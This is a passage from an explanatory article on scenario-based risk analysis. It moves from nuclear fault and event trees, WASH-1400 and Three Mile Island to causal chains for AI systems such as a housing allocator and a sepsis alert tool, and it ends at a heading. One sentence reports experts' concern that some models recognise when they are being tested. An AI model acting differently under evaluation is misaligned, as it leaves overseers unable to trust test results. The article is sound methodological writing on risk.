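# Scenario-based risk analysis for AI systems: building causal chains from hazard to harm and comparing their plausibility

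## What is a risk scenario?

A risk scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm that somebody suffers. In scenario-based risk analysis, an analyst writes out the scenarios that could arise from a technology or an installation, then compares how believable and how likely they are. The quantified version of this method began in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*), and researchers are now adapting it to artificial intelligence (AI).

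A hypothetical city uses an AI system to decide who gets emergency housing support. Biased allocation of public services is also one of the hypothetical cases in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A list of the risks of the city's system might have only one entry, "bias".

The same risk can be written as a chain of events. The city trained the system on ten years of decisions in which caseworkers had turned down applicants from one district more often than others with the same needs. A family from that district applies, and the system scores it below the cut-off. A caseworker should check every low score, but she has ninety files that day and confirms the score. The refusal letter gives no reason, so the family does not know what to appeal against and misses the deadline. Three weeks later, the family loses its flat.

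The two versions describe the same risk, but a reader can't tell from the word "bias" who gets hurt, how badly, or what the city could do about it. With the causal chain, the city can count how many low scores its caseworkers overturn. It can also put a reason in the letter, which costs almost nothing and might save the appeal even if the system stays just as biased. Anyone who doubts the scenario can point to the step they don't believe.

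### The basic terms

A **hazard** is a source of possible harm, here the skew that the system picked up from the old decisions. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anybody. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for every vessel, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, an ocean liner.

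The **initiating event** starts the chain. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) suggested finding it by first writing down how things go when they go to plan, then looking for points where events could depart from that plan. In the city, the plan is that a family in need applies, scores above the cut-off and receives support. The initiating event occurs when the system gives such a family a low score. Different events can follow, so each initiating event produces a tree of scenarios, usually with several possible outcomes, which Kaplan called end states.

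What happens next depends largely on **barriers**, meaning anything that can stop the chain at a given step. The caseworker's check and the appeal are both barriers, and in the story both fail. If either had worked, the same low score would have led only to a few weeks' delay.

**Harm** is the damage that somebody or something actually suffers, and **severity** is how large that damage is. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) limits harm to physical or psychological injury or damage, which is a little narrow for AI systems. Here, harm also includes damage to rights and institutions. For example, a family that the city refuses because of its address has suffered a wrong even if it finds the rent elsewhere.

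**Likelihood** is the probability or expected frequency of an event or a whole scenario. Kaplan distinguished three forms. When a situation repeats, as with thousands of housing applications, the analyst can state a frequency. For a one-off event, such as a mission to Mars, the analyst can state only a degree of confidence. The third form combines the two. The event has a frequency, but nobody has measured it, so the analyst draws a curve showing how confident they are in each possible value. Kaplan thought this form was by far the most useful.

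Kaplan and Garrick proposed a way to give a degree of confidence a fixed meaning. Their example is a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, from which one is drawn blind. Giving any statement a probability of 0.632 means you are as confident that it is true as you would be that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower.

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the hazard and the conditions that must hold beforehand, lists the events in causal order (including human actions), marks where barriers may succeed or fail, and states the final harm. The housing story meets this definition, but it doesn't specify how many people the hazard could reach, how vulnerable they are, or how anyone responds, all of which also affect the risk.

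### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick held that someone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be if it did. One answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and its consequence $x$. The risk is the set of all of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

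The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by the same questions, which it calls the "risk triplet" in its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis*.

The scenario comes first because likelihood and consequence can't be estimated without one. An official who asks experts for the probability of "bias" will get different numbers, but the experts may not be disagreeing, because one is thinking of a skewed score and another of an eviction. The consequence also depends on the scenario, since a wrongly low score does no damage if the caseworker catches it.

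The definition also keeps probability and consequence separate. Many people define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick thought was misleading. Some invented figures for the housing system show why.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Families wrongly refused | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers miss scattered errors | 0.1 | 10 | 0.121 |
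| One district scores low until the yearly audit | 0.02 | 100 | 0.021 |
| A faulty update shuts out applicants across the city | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Multiplying the probability by the number of families gives one family a year in both the first and third rows, although no mayor would treat the two alike. The expected damage across all three rows is four families a year, and nobody could tell from that total that the third row exists. Kaplan and Garrick instead kept the whole distribution. The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up, which is valid as long as the scenarios don't overlap. Plotting it against the number of families gives what they called a risk curve. When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, the result is a set of curves.

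Not everyone accepts that the set of triplets *is* the risk. Aven and colleagues list it as one of several ways to describe risk, along with expected loss, and add that none of these descriptions is risk itself. The dispute changes little for someone building chains, who has to make the list either way. It matters more once the list is finished and someone wants to treat it as a complete account of the risk.

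Critics of a famous American reactor study raised the same objection, arguing that the possible scenarios are infinite and any list is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row, $s_{N+1}$, for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability like any other. There is some evidence for this estimate, because any scenario that had already happened would have its own row, so nothing in the "other" row has happened yet. This evidence is useful for reactors that have operated for many years, but much weaker for an AI system that its developer replaces within months, where the probability of the "other" row is close to a guess.

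### Possible, plausible and probable

Van der Helm (2006) observed in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that people who work with scenarios often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. A scenario is *possible* if nothing rules it out. It is *plausible* if it is consistent with what is known, so that an informed person checking each step would find none they had to reject. It is *probable* if one expects it to happen more often than not, or at least often.

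Safety engineers use possible, plausible and probable scenarios. *Risk Assessment*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand, defines the worst-case scenario as the most damaging one that is physically possible, however unlikely. The worst *credible* scenario is the most damaging one that a reasonable person could believe, and a reference scenario represents the accidents that the analysts consider likely. In the city, it is possible that the system refuses every applicant for a year and nobody notices. It is plausible that it disadvantages one district until an auditor checks, and it is probable that it makes wrong decisions about a few families in its first month.

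Most definitions of plausibility reviewed in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) treat it as an expression of uncertainty, which makes it similar to probability without a number. Ordinary readers also seem to understand it this way. In an experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025), people asked for "plausible" future values chose about the same ones as people asked for "probable" values. Only the word "surprising" drew more extreme answers. A manager who asks staff for plausible accidents to get them thinking beyond the likely ones may therefore get only the likely ones.

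Plausibility and probability are still worth distinguishing because they are assessed differently. An analyst tests plausibility by examining the links in a causal chain, but judging probability also requires weighing how often those links would hold together. A plausible chain can therefore be very improbable. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, doubt that anyone has to choose between the two. There is no reason to do so for AI risks, since an analyst can discard the implausible chains and then estimate the probability of the rest.

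### Forecasts, threat models and safety cases

Unlike a forecast, a risk scenario is not a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, so the housing chain is just as useful if every family keeps its flat this year.

Risk scenarios are more similar to the scenarios used in strategic planning. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) found broad agreement among definitions in that field that a planning scenario is a plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces and part of a set of meaningful alternatives. A planning scenario might describe the whole economy in 2040, whereas a risk scenario traces how one hazard leads to one harm.

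A threat model is a risk scenario in which an adversary intends to cause the harm. The list entry "misuse" becomes a threat model once the analyst writes down that a criminal group uses a released AI model to write convincing emails to a power company's staff, obtains a password and shuts down part of the grid. The risk lexicon of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) calls the steps of such a plan an "attack path". It also notes that these chains are harder to analyse than accidents because an adversary who meets a new barrier can change the plan.

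A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. People writing a safety case look for evidence to support that claim, while people writing scenarios look for ways things can go wrong. Touzet and colleagues warn against substituting one for the other, since a persuasive safety case can leave plausible failures unexamined, though a good set of scenarios can serve as evidence in a safety case.

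### Why AI calls for scenarios

AI developers already test their systems heavily, but most of those tests measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in software or answer questions about a pathogen. Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both stress that a capability is a source of risk, but that its score does not measure the risk itself. (The papers share two authors, so these opinions are not fully independent.) Suppose a model does very well on a hacking test. Its score would be the same whether the developer released it to everyone or only to fifty vetted security firms, but the risk would differ. To get from the score to a harm, one also needs to know who would use the model, against which targets, and what defences stand in the way, and a written chain includes these as steps.

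Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that the newest models all score near the maximum on some tests, and that some models can recognise when they are being tested. They still thought test scores were useful as signs that a capability exists, and wanted tests tailored to particular scenarios, which requires writing the scenarios first.

The other reason is the lack of records. Insurers don't need to imagine scenarios to price car accidents, because millions of accidents have already happened. The catastrophic harms that most worry AI researchers have little or no precedent, and the records that do exist have gaps. According to Jackson and colleagues, incidents are reported selectively, and the reports often note that something happened without detailing what the AI system contributed. Public catalogues of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's part in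 an attack even when other sources confirm it. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary routine, it also becomes hard to establish what the same attacks would have looked like without it.

Kaplan and Garrick saw probability as the right tool for situations in which data are short, so they did not treat missing data as a reason to give up. This is sound, but for AI the probabilities come largely from experts, who, as Jackson and colleagues concede, struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. A causal chain helps somewhat by dividing one unanswerable question into smaller ones, some of which can be answered. For example, a power company can find out how often its staff open a fake email, even though nobody has statistics on AI-assisted attacks that black out a region.

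Researchers disagree about how useful a causal chain is without numerical estimates. Touzet and colleagues maintain that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. Jackson and colleagues want estimates just as much, but they also see value in building the chain, because doing so makes assumptions explicit and shows which steps lack evidence. The housing case supports their view, at least for small decisions, since the city can see that a refusal letter should give a reason without knowing any probabilities. To decide whether to switch the system off altogether, however, the city would want to know how many families the scenario is likely to affect.

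## How do other fields build and use risk scenarios?

Other fields have argued for decades about whether scenarios need probabilities. Engineers who study nuclear reactors assign a probability to each step in a chain of events and calculate how often the whole chain should occur. Company strategists and climate researchers mostly describe several possible futures without saying which is more likely. Readers trusted the engineers' numbers too much, and they made up their own probabilities for climate scenarios that had none.

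### Fault trees and event trees

To build a **fault tree**, an analyst writes an accident at the top, lists what could cause it, and then lists the causes of each cause until they reach failures with known probabilities. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves on parallel pipes. The flow stops only if both valves fail, so they belong under an AND gate. If the valves were one behind the other on a single pipe, either failure would stop the flow, so they would belong under an OR gate.

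Suppose a hospital ward loses power only if the grid fails and the backup supply fails too. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start (probability 0.02) or if the switch that connects it sticks (0.01). If the two faults are independent, the OR gate gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)(1 - 0.01) \approx 0.03$$

The grid fails about once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. The AND gate multiplies this rate by the 0.03 probability that the backup fails, so the ward loses power 0.015 times a year, or about once in 67 years. The hospital can also use the tree to decide what to fix. A perfect switch would reduce the rate to 0.01 times a year, while a generator that always started would reduce it to 0.005.

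An **event tree** runs the other way, from an initiating event forward to everything that could follow. At each barrier, the tree splits into a branch where the barrier works and one where it doesn't. In the hospital, the initiating event is the grid failure. If the backup fails as well, the patients' ventilators switch to their own batteries, which work 99 times in 100. If the batteries fail too, nurses pump air by hand, and they reach the patients in time in 9 cases out of 10.

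| What follows the grid failure | Times a year |
|---|---|
| The backup supply works | 0.485 |
| The backup fails and the batteries take over | 0.01485 |
| The batteries fail too, but nurses arrive in time | 0.000135 |
| The nurses arrive too late | 0.000015 |

The last row's figure of about once in 67,000 years assumes that the batteries are no more likely to be dead when the generator has failed than at any other time. Suppose one contractor services both and, in a busy year, skips both. The batteries might then be dead in one out of ten cases where the generator has failed, instead of one in a hundred, and patients would come to harm about once in 6,700 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to overlook because the tree looks complete without it.

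Another limitation of the gates is that they treat events as yes or no, a large simplification that Lewis and colleagues illustrate with valves and fires. A valve can be open, closed or leaking, and a fire can be anything from a smouldering cable to a burning building.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first big test of these trees was on American nuclear reactors. US regulators had long relied on "maximum credible accidents". *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), describes how a designer had to show that the plant could cope with a list of credible accidents, such as losing its outside power supply. A meteor strike was possible but not credible, so nobody had to design for it. Engineers judged what was credible from experience, without calculating it.

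In 1953 the head of statistics at the Hanford plutonium reactors, which General Electric ran for the government, proposed a way to calculate the risk of a disaster. He described a disaster as a "chain of events" made up of small malfunctions and mistakes, and he wanted to study each event separately and then combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. It had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and the reactors.

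WASH-740, a 1957 government report, described an alarming worst-case reactor accident without calculating its probability. Some of the experts who were asked for a probability refused to give one. Opponents of nuclear power made good use of the report. In 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed, tried to add probabilities to an update. Its contractor estimated between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion a year. The AEC did not believe these figures and did not publish the update.

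It tried again in 1972, with Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in charge. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace what could happen after a pipe break or another disturbance, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail when needed. For the sequences that ended in a melted core, the team also estimated how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would take it and how many people it would kill.

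The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimated that, with 100 plants running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion a year, compared with one in two million for lightning and one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The team acknowledged that its probability estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and its consequence estimates by a factor of four.

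Bartel writes that the chairman of the AEC, Dixy Lee Ray, had already presented draft results to Congress by comparing the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, whereas the reactor figures were based on at most a few hundred years of operating experience and a lot of engineering judgement.

#### What the Lewis review found

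Complaints from Congress led the NRC to set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. The group called the study a conscientious and honest effort and judged its method sound, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that a core melt was very unlikely. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that a factor of five was too small.

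The control rods show what they meant. Operators stop a reactor by inserting these rods into the core, and Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so $P_1 = 10^{-4}$. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is $P_1^3 = 10^{-12}$. The team took this as the lower bound. For the upper bound it assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, the others fail with it, which gives $10^{-2} \times P_1 = 10^{-6}$. It then placed the answer halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale:

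$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Nobody had shown that the true value lay halfway between the bounds, or that a logarithmic scale was the right one. The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about $10^{-6}$, several hundred times higher than the logarithmic midpoint. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. They also pointed out that the lower bound was absurdly low because it assumed there were no common causes, yet it lowered the answer by a factor of a thousand.

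Better evidence was available by then, though it was thin because it rested on one actual event. A test in Germany had found a reactor's shutdown system out of order, and NRC staff had compared that one case with 659 reactor-years of experience. They estimated about six failures per 100,000 times the system was needed, four to five times the study's figure.

The reviewers also objected that Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. In one of the two reactors, an automatic pump shutdown cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt tenfold, but many of the other 98 lacked this feature. The reviewers found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not trace its calculations, and they said its short public summary left out most of the doubts.

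Not everyone agreed that the errors could have gone either way. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written for the electricity industry's research institute, compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews and concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. Even so, it agreed with the study's critics that the error bars were too narrow, by its own estimate by a factor of 13.

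In its policy statement of January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It also said it wanted its staff to use the method more widely. Both decisions were reasonable, since the reviewers had criticized the inputs and arithmetic but had not objected to the trees.

#### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the policy statement, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. The operators therefore believed the valve had closed, and they shut down pumps that the core needed. Part of the core melted. The commission judged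 that without the operators' mistakes this would have been a minor incident.

The Reactor Safety Study had anticipated some of this. Before 1975, engineers worried mainly about a large pipe bursting. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and the Three Mile Island accident involved a small leak. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding and the study's warnings about human error. But no branch in the study's trees had operators switching off pumps because they misread their instruments. The study's pressurised-water reactor also differed in design from the one at Three Mile Island, so its accident sequences did not apply directly.

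People still disagree about what the accident proved. Bartel credits the study with predicting that the containment building would hold most of the radioactivity. Pigford, one of the commissioners, instead listed it in *Supplemental View* among the studies that had led people to expect far more damage and far larger releases than occurred. The study describes many possible accidents, so both sides can find support in it.

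Its core-melt figure is easier to check, at least roughly. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors by 1978. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1.5%. At five times that rate, the top of the stated range, it was about 7%. The Three Mile Island accident doesn't refute the estimate, because unlikely events can happen and the core only partially melted, but it does make it harder to believe that the estimate was 12 times too high.

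The method survived because it had been useful in ways that did not depend on the final number. The study found that the largest contributor to core-melt risk in its pressurised-water reactor was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water through in only one direction. By 1978 the plants with that problem had dealt with it. The study also drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all its power, although the NRC did not write a rule about it until 1988. In 1995 the NRC formally called for more use of probabilities to complement its older design rules.

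### Finding the scenarios in the first place

Calculations from a tree include only the branches that somebody thought to draw. Engineers have several methods for finding branches, most of which need no probabilities. A hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, at a rate that a nurse types in, can illustrate how these methods differ.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the pump part by part, asking how the motor, the battery and each sensor could fail, what would happen then, and whether anyone would notice. Many companies score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. FMEA covers parts thoroughly but usually one at a time, so it tends to miss accidents that require two small failures together.

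Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which starts from what the design is meant to do. The team takes a quantity such as flow and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". By considering "more flow", the team quickly gets to the nurse who types 50 instead of 5. An FMEA of the parts might have missed this error, because no part has failed.

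A bow-tie diagram shows an event's causes and consequences on one page. The knot in the middle is the moment when control is lost, here "the patient receives too much painkiller". The left side shows the causes and the barriers that could stop them, such as a maximum dose in the software. The right side shows the consequences and the barriers that could limit them, such as an alarm that sounds when the patient's breathing slows. The diagram is essentially a fault tree joined to an event tree, usually without the numbers. Ward staff can read it without training.

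Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst maps who or what controls what, then asks whether each command could cause harm if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or stops too soon. The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was an overlooked mismatch between a sensor and software that each worked on their own. On this account, the sensor registered a jolt when the legs unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the ground.

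The indicator light at Three Mile Island was a similar problem. It correctly showed that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the operators needed to know whether the valve was actually closed. An FMEA could have listed "valve sticks open" and "light fails" without anyone noticing that a working light could mislead the operators.

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. It distinguishes a hazard from a *hazardous situation*, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. In the pump example, the hazard is the overdose that the drug could cause. The hazardous situation arises when the nurse mistypes the rate, confirms it and leaves the patient connected to a pump running ten times too fast. The patient is harmed only if he stops breathing, which may not happen because the nurse may come back within a minute.

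This extra step lets a manufacturer estimate two probabilities separately. If one infusion in 10,000 runs at a dangerous rate, and one in 50 of those patients is seriously harmed, the risk is one in 500,000 infusions. The manufacturer may be able to learn a lot about the error rate from its own records, but only doctors can judge how often the error injures someone. When nobody can estimate the probability, the manufacturer follows the standard by listing the possible consequences and basing its decisions on those. This is the honest approach for many software faults, because a program doesn't wear out at a steady rate as a motor does.

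### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planning came out of nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation (a research institute close to the US Air Force), began writing detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. There were no records from which to calculate the probability of such a war, but Kahn thought the accounts were useful because they made officers look at the decisions along the way, some of which they could still change.

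The oil company Shell took up the idea around 1970. Its planner Pierre Wack thought the company's forecasts were most likely to fail when managers needed them most, just as the market changed. In the early 1970s his team presented scenarios in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped, as it did in late 1973. Most accounts of this episode come from people at Shell, and nobody knows how the company would have fared without the scenarios.

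Planners in this tradition have practical reasons for leaving out probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who worked at Shell after Wack, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that managers who see probabilities will take only the most likely scenario seriously. He was also wary of presenting exactly three scenarios, because people treat the middle one as the forecast. Planners want to find a decision that works in several futures, so the company doesn't need to know which one will happen.

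### The reasonable worst case

The British government has to divide one budget among floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, which limits how freely it can plan. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal security risk assessment. For each risk, officials write one **reasonable worst-case scenario**, the worst version they still consider plausible after setting aside the extremes.

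Using the same kind of scenario for every risk makes the comparison between risks fair. Otherwise, a department that described a mild flood would be at a disadvantage to one that described a terrible cyberattack. Under internal guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk and base it on intelligence reports, data or past events. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies much the same method to diseases and other health threats, states explicitly that the scenario is not a forecast.

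Officials score each scenario after writing it. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), likelihood runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance that the scenario occurs |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Impact scores also go up to 5. Officials consider seven kinds of damage, including to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences drive the overall score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, explains that officials judge each kind of damage by how widely it spreads, how large it is and how long it lasts. Experts from universities, industry, charities and local government then challenge the results. The 2026 edition contains 95 risks, including eight linked variants of others.

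The scenario for a new pandemic assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and it scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The likelihood score applies to this scenario, not to pandemics in general. A milder outbreak might be much more likely and would call for different preparations. Britain's pandemic plans before Covid-19 were also based on a scenario of this kind, for influenza.

The likelihood scores can also mislead because they cover different periods. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural events over five years, but of malicious acts over only two, because malicious threats change faster. A flood with a 10% chance in five years has about a 2% chance in any one year, while a cyberattack with a 10% chance in two years has about a 5% chance per year, yet both score 4. Two risks in the same row of the chart may therefore differ more in yearly likelihood than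 they appear to.

Touzet and colleagues count the register among the semi-quantitative methods, which seems right because it places scenarios in numerical bands wide enough for experts to agree on. It works best for sudden events. The government separately assesses problems it considers slow-moving, including climate change and the evolving impact of AI, but departments must describe how these make the sudden events worse.

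### When readers supply the probability

Climate researchers face a harder version of the problem because future warming depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on decisions nobody has made yet. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published forty emission scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

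The next year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials would need to know how seriously to take each scenario, and that if the experts would not estimate the probabilities, users would guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that future emissions are not like the throw of a die, because people respond to what they expect. A government that reads a frightening scenario may act to prevent it. Both arguments were good, but users did end up guessing the probabilities, as Schneider had feared.

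In 2011 researchers published a new set of four pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy coal use. Climate modellers found it useful because the effects of a strong push on the climate are easier to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather. The researchers had taken it from the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy, and did not present it as the most likely future.

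Many studies of crops, coastlines and economic damage still described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the world we would get if governments did nothing more. If a city treats the difference between RCP8.5 and a low-emission pathway as the benefit of climate policy, it credits policy with preventing coal use that might not have happened anyway. Newspapers then reported the studies' results as what scientists expected, though in most cases no scientist had claimed this.

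Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made this complaint in a 2020 *Nature* article, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while coal use had stopped growing quickly and clean energy was getting cheaper. Under the policies of the time, they expected around 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

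Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They argued that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, closer than any of the other three pathways. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the four pathways had hardly diverged by 2020 and the match depended partly on uncertain estimates of emissions from clearing land. It still has some force for planning a few decades ahead, but it is little help in estimating coal use in 2090.

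In 2021 the IPCC still gave its scenarios no probabilities, but it noted that, given recent changes in the energy sector, researchers considered the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, to be low. The researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models now judge that emissions that high have become implausible, and their new highest pathway lies below SSP5-8.5. So RCP8.5 now appears mainly in thousands of older studies and in comparisons with them.

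Very strong warming remains possible even with lower emissions, if the climate is more sensitive than most models suggest. People who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" treated an emissions scenario as a forecast of harm, and so does anyone who concludes that the danger has passed because RCP8.5 now looks less likely.

Something similar happened with reactor risk analysis. The 1957 report gave a worst case without calculating its probability, and the unpublished update gave even larger consequences. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review group, recalls in Bartel's history that opponents of nuclear power came to assume that every damaged core would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. Derbyshire found that people understand "plausible" much as they understand "probable", which suggests that a warning on the first page would not have helped much.

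### What each approach gains and loses

Putting probabilities on scenarios lets analysts add them up and see which scenarios matter. Rasmussen's team could therefore tell that small leaks deserved more attention than the burst pipe everybody worried about. Probabilities also make it easier for others to correct the analysis. Lewis and colleagues could challenge the control-rod figure because the team had written down each step that led to it. Critics can't do this when a strategist says only that a future is worth thinking about.

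But the calculation gives more weight to failures with known rates. Engineers can count how often valves stick, but they can estimate much less well how often a tired operator will misunderstand a light. If they leave out the operator's error because they lack a number for it, they in effect give it a probability of zero. This problem is worse for AI systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify the main ways to fail in advance, which is reasonable for a pump but doubtful for a language model that people use for almost anything.

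Scenario planners can include wars, political decisions and technologies that don't exist yet. But if they weight all their scenarios equally, they have no basis for deciding which to prepare for first when money is short. Their scenarios are also hard to prove wrong, since Wack could have said he never predicted any of Shell's scenarios if none of them had happened.

Most industries that can kill people set fixed requirements for events they will not accept at all and use probabilities for the rest. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in all five fields they examined (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines). For example, a reactor must survive certain accidents whatever their calculated likelihood.

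For scenarios without good data, Lewis and colleagues recommended drawing the trees anyway, to see how an accident could happen, and stating the limits of what anyone knows. They advised giving upper and lower bounds where the evidence supports them, and otherwise no number. This advice suits AI better than either calculating probabilities to three decimal places or telling stories without weighing how likely they are. The bounds would often be wide, but a range such as one in a million to one in a hundred would show readers that the probability isn't known precisely.

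## How is a chain from an AI system to a harm built?

Before writing any events, an analyst chooses the system, setting and harm that the chain will cover. The analyst then chooses which scenarios to write, because there are always more than time allows.

A hospital tool that warns staff about sepsis is a useful example because researchers have tested one in several hospitals, with mixed results. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can kill quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis prediction tool from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score exceeds the hospital's threshold (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

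### System, setting and harm

Jackson and colleagues want analysts to assess the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools and interfaces. For the sepsis tool, the system includes the threshold, the screen where the alert appears and the nurse who has to react to it.

Epic released the tool in 2018 and replaced it with a substantially different version in 2022. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the old one. So a chain about "the Epic model" that is realistic for one hospital could be out of date for another. The chains below are about an invented city hospital that uses the new version and sends its alerts to the ward nurses.

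The harm is that a patient with sepsis dies because antibiotics came too late. The chain has to continue past "the tool misses a case", because a missed case hurts nobody if a nurse notices that the patient is ill. Touzet and colleagues criticize published AI scenarios for usually leaving out some of the steps between hazard and harm.

The harm also needs a unit. The hospital can count hours between the first signs of sepsis in a patient's record and the first dose of antibiotics more easily than it can count deaths caused by delay. Few patients die on any one ward, and it is hard to tell which of them earlier treatment would have saved. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality, but this is an association, so it converts hours into deaths only roughly. Hours of delay also don't measure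 the harm to patients who get antibiotics they don't need because of a false alert, so that harm needs its own chain.

### Choosing which scenarios to write

The simplest way to find scenarios is to start from the harm and ask what could have caused it. Antibiotics might come late because the tool never raised an alert, because it raised one and nobody acted, or because somebody falsified the records the tool uses. This may be enough for a tool with one job, but researchers have published more elaborate methods for general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for almost anything.

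#### Actor, target and vector

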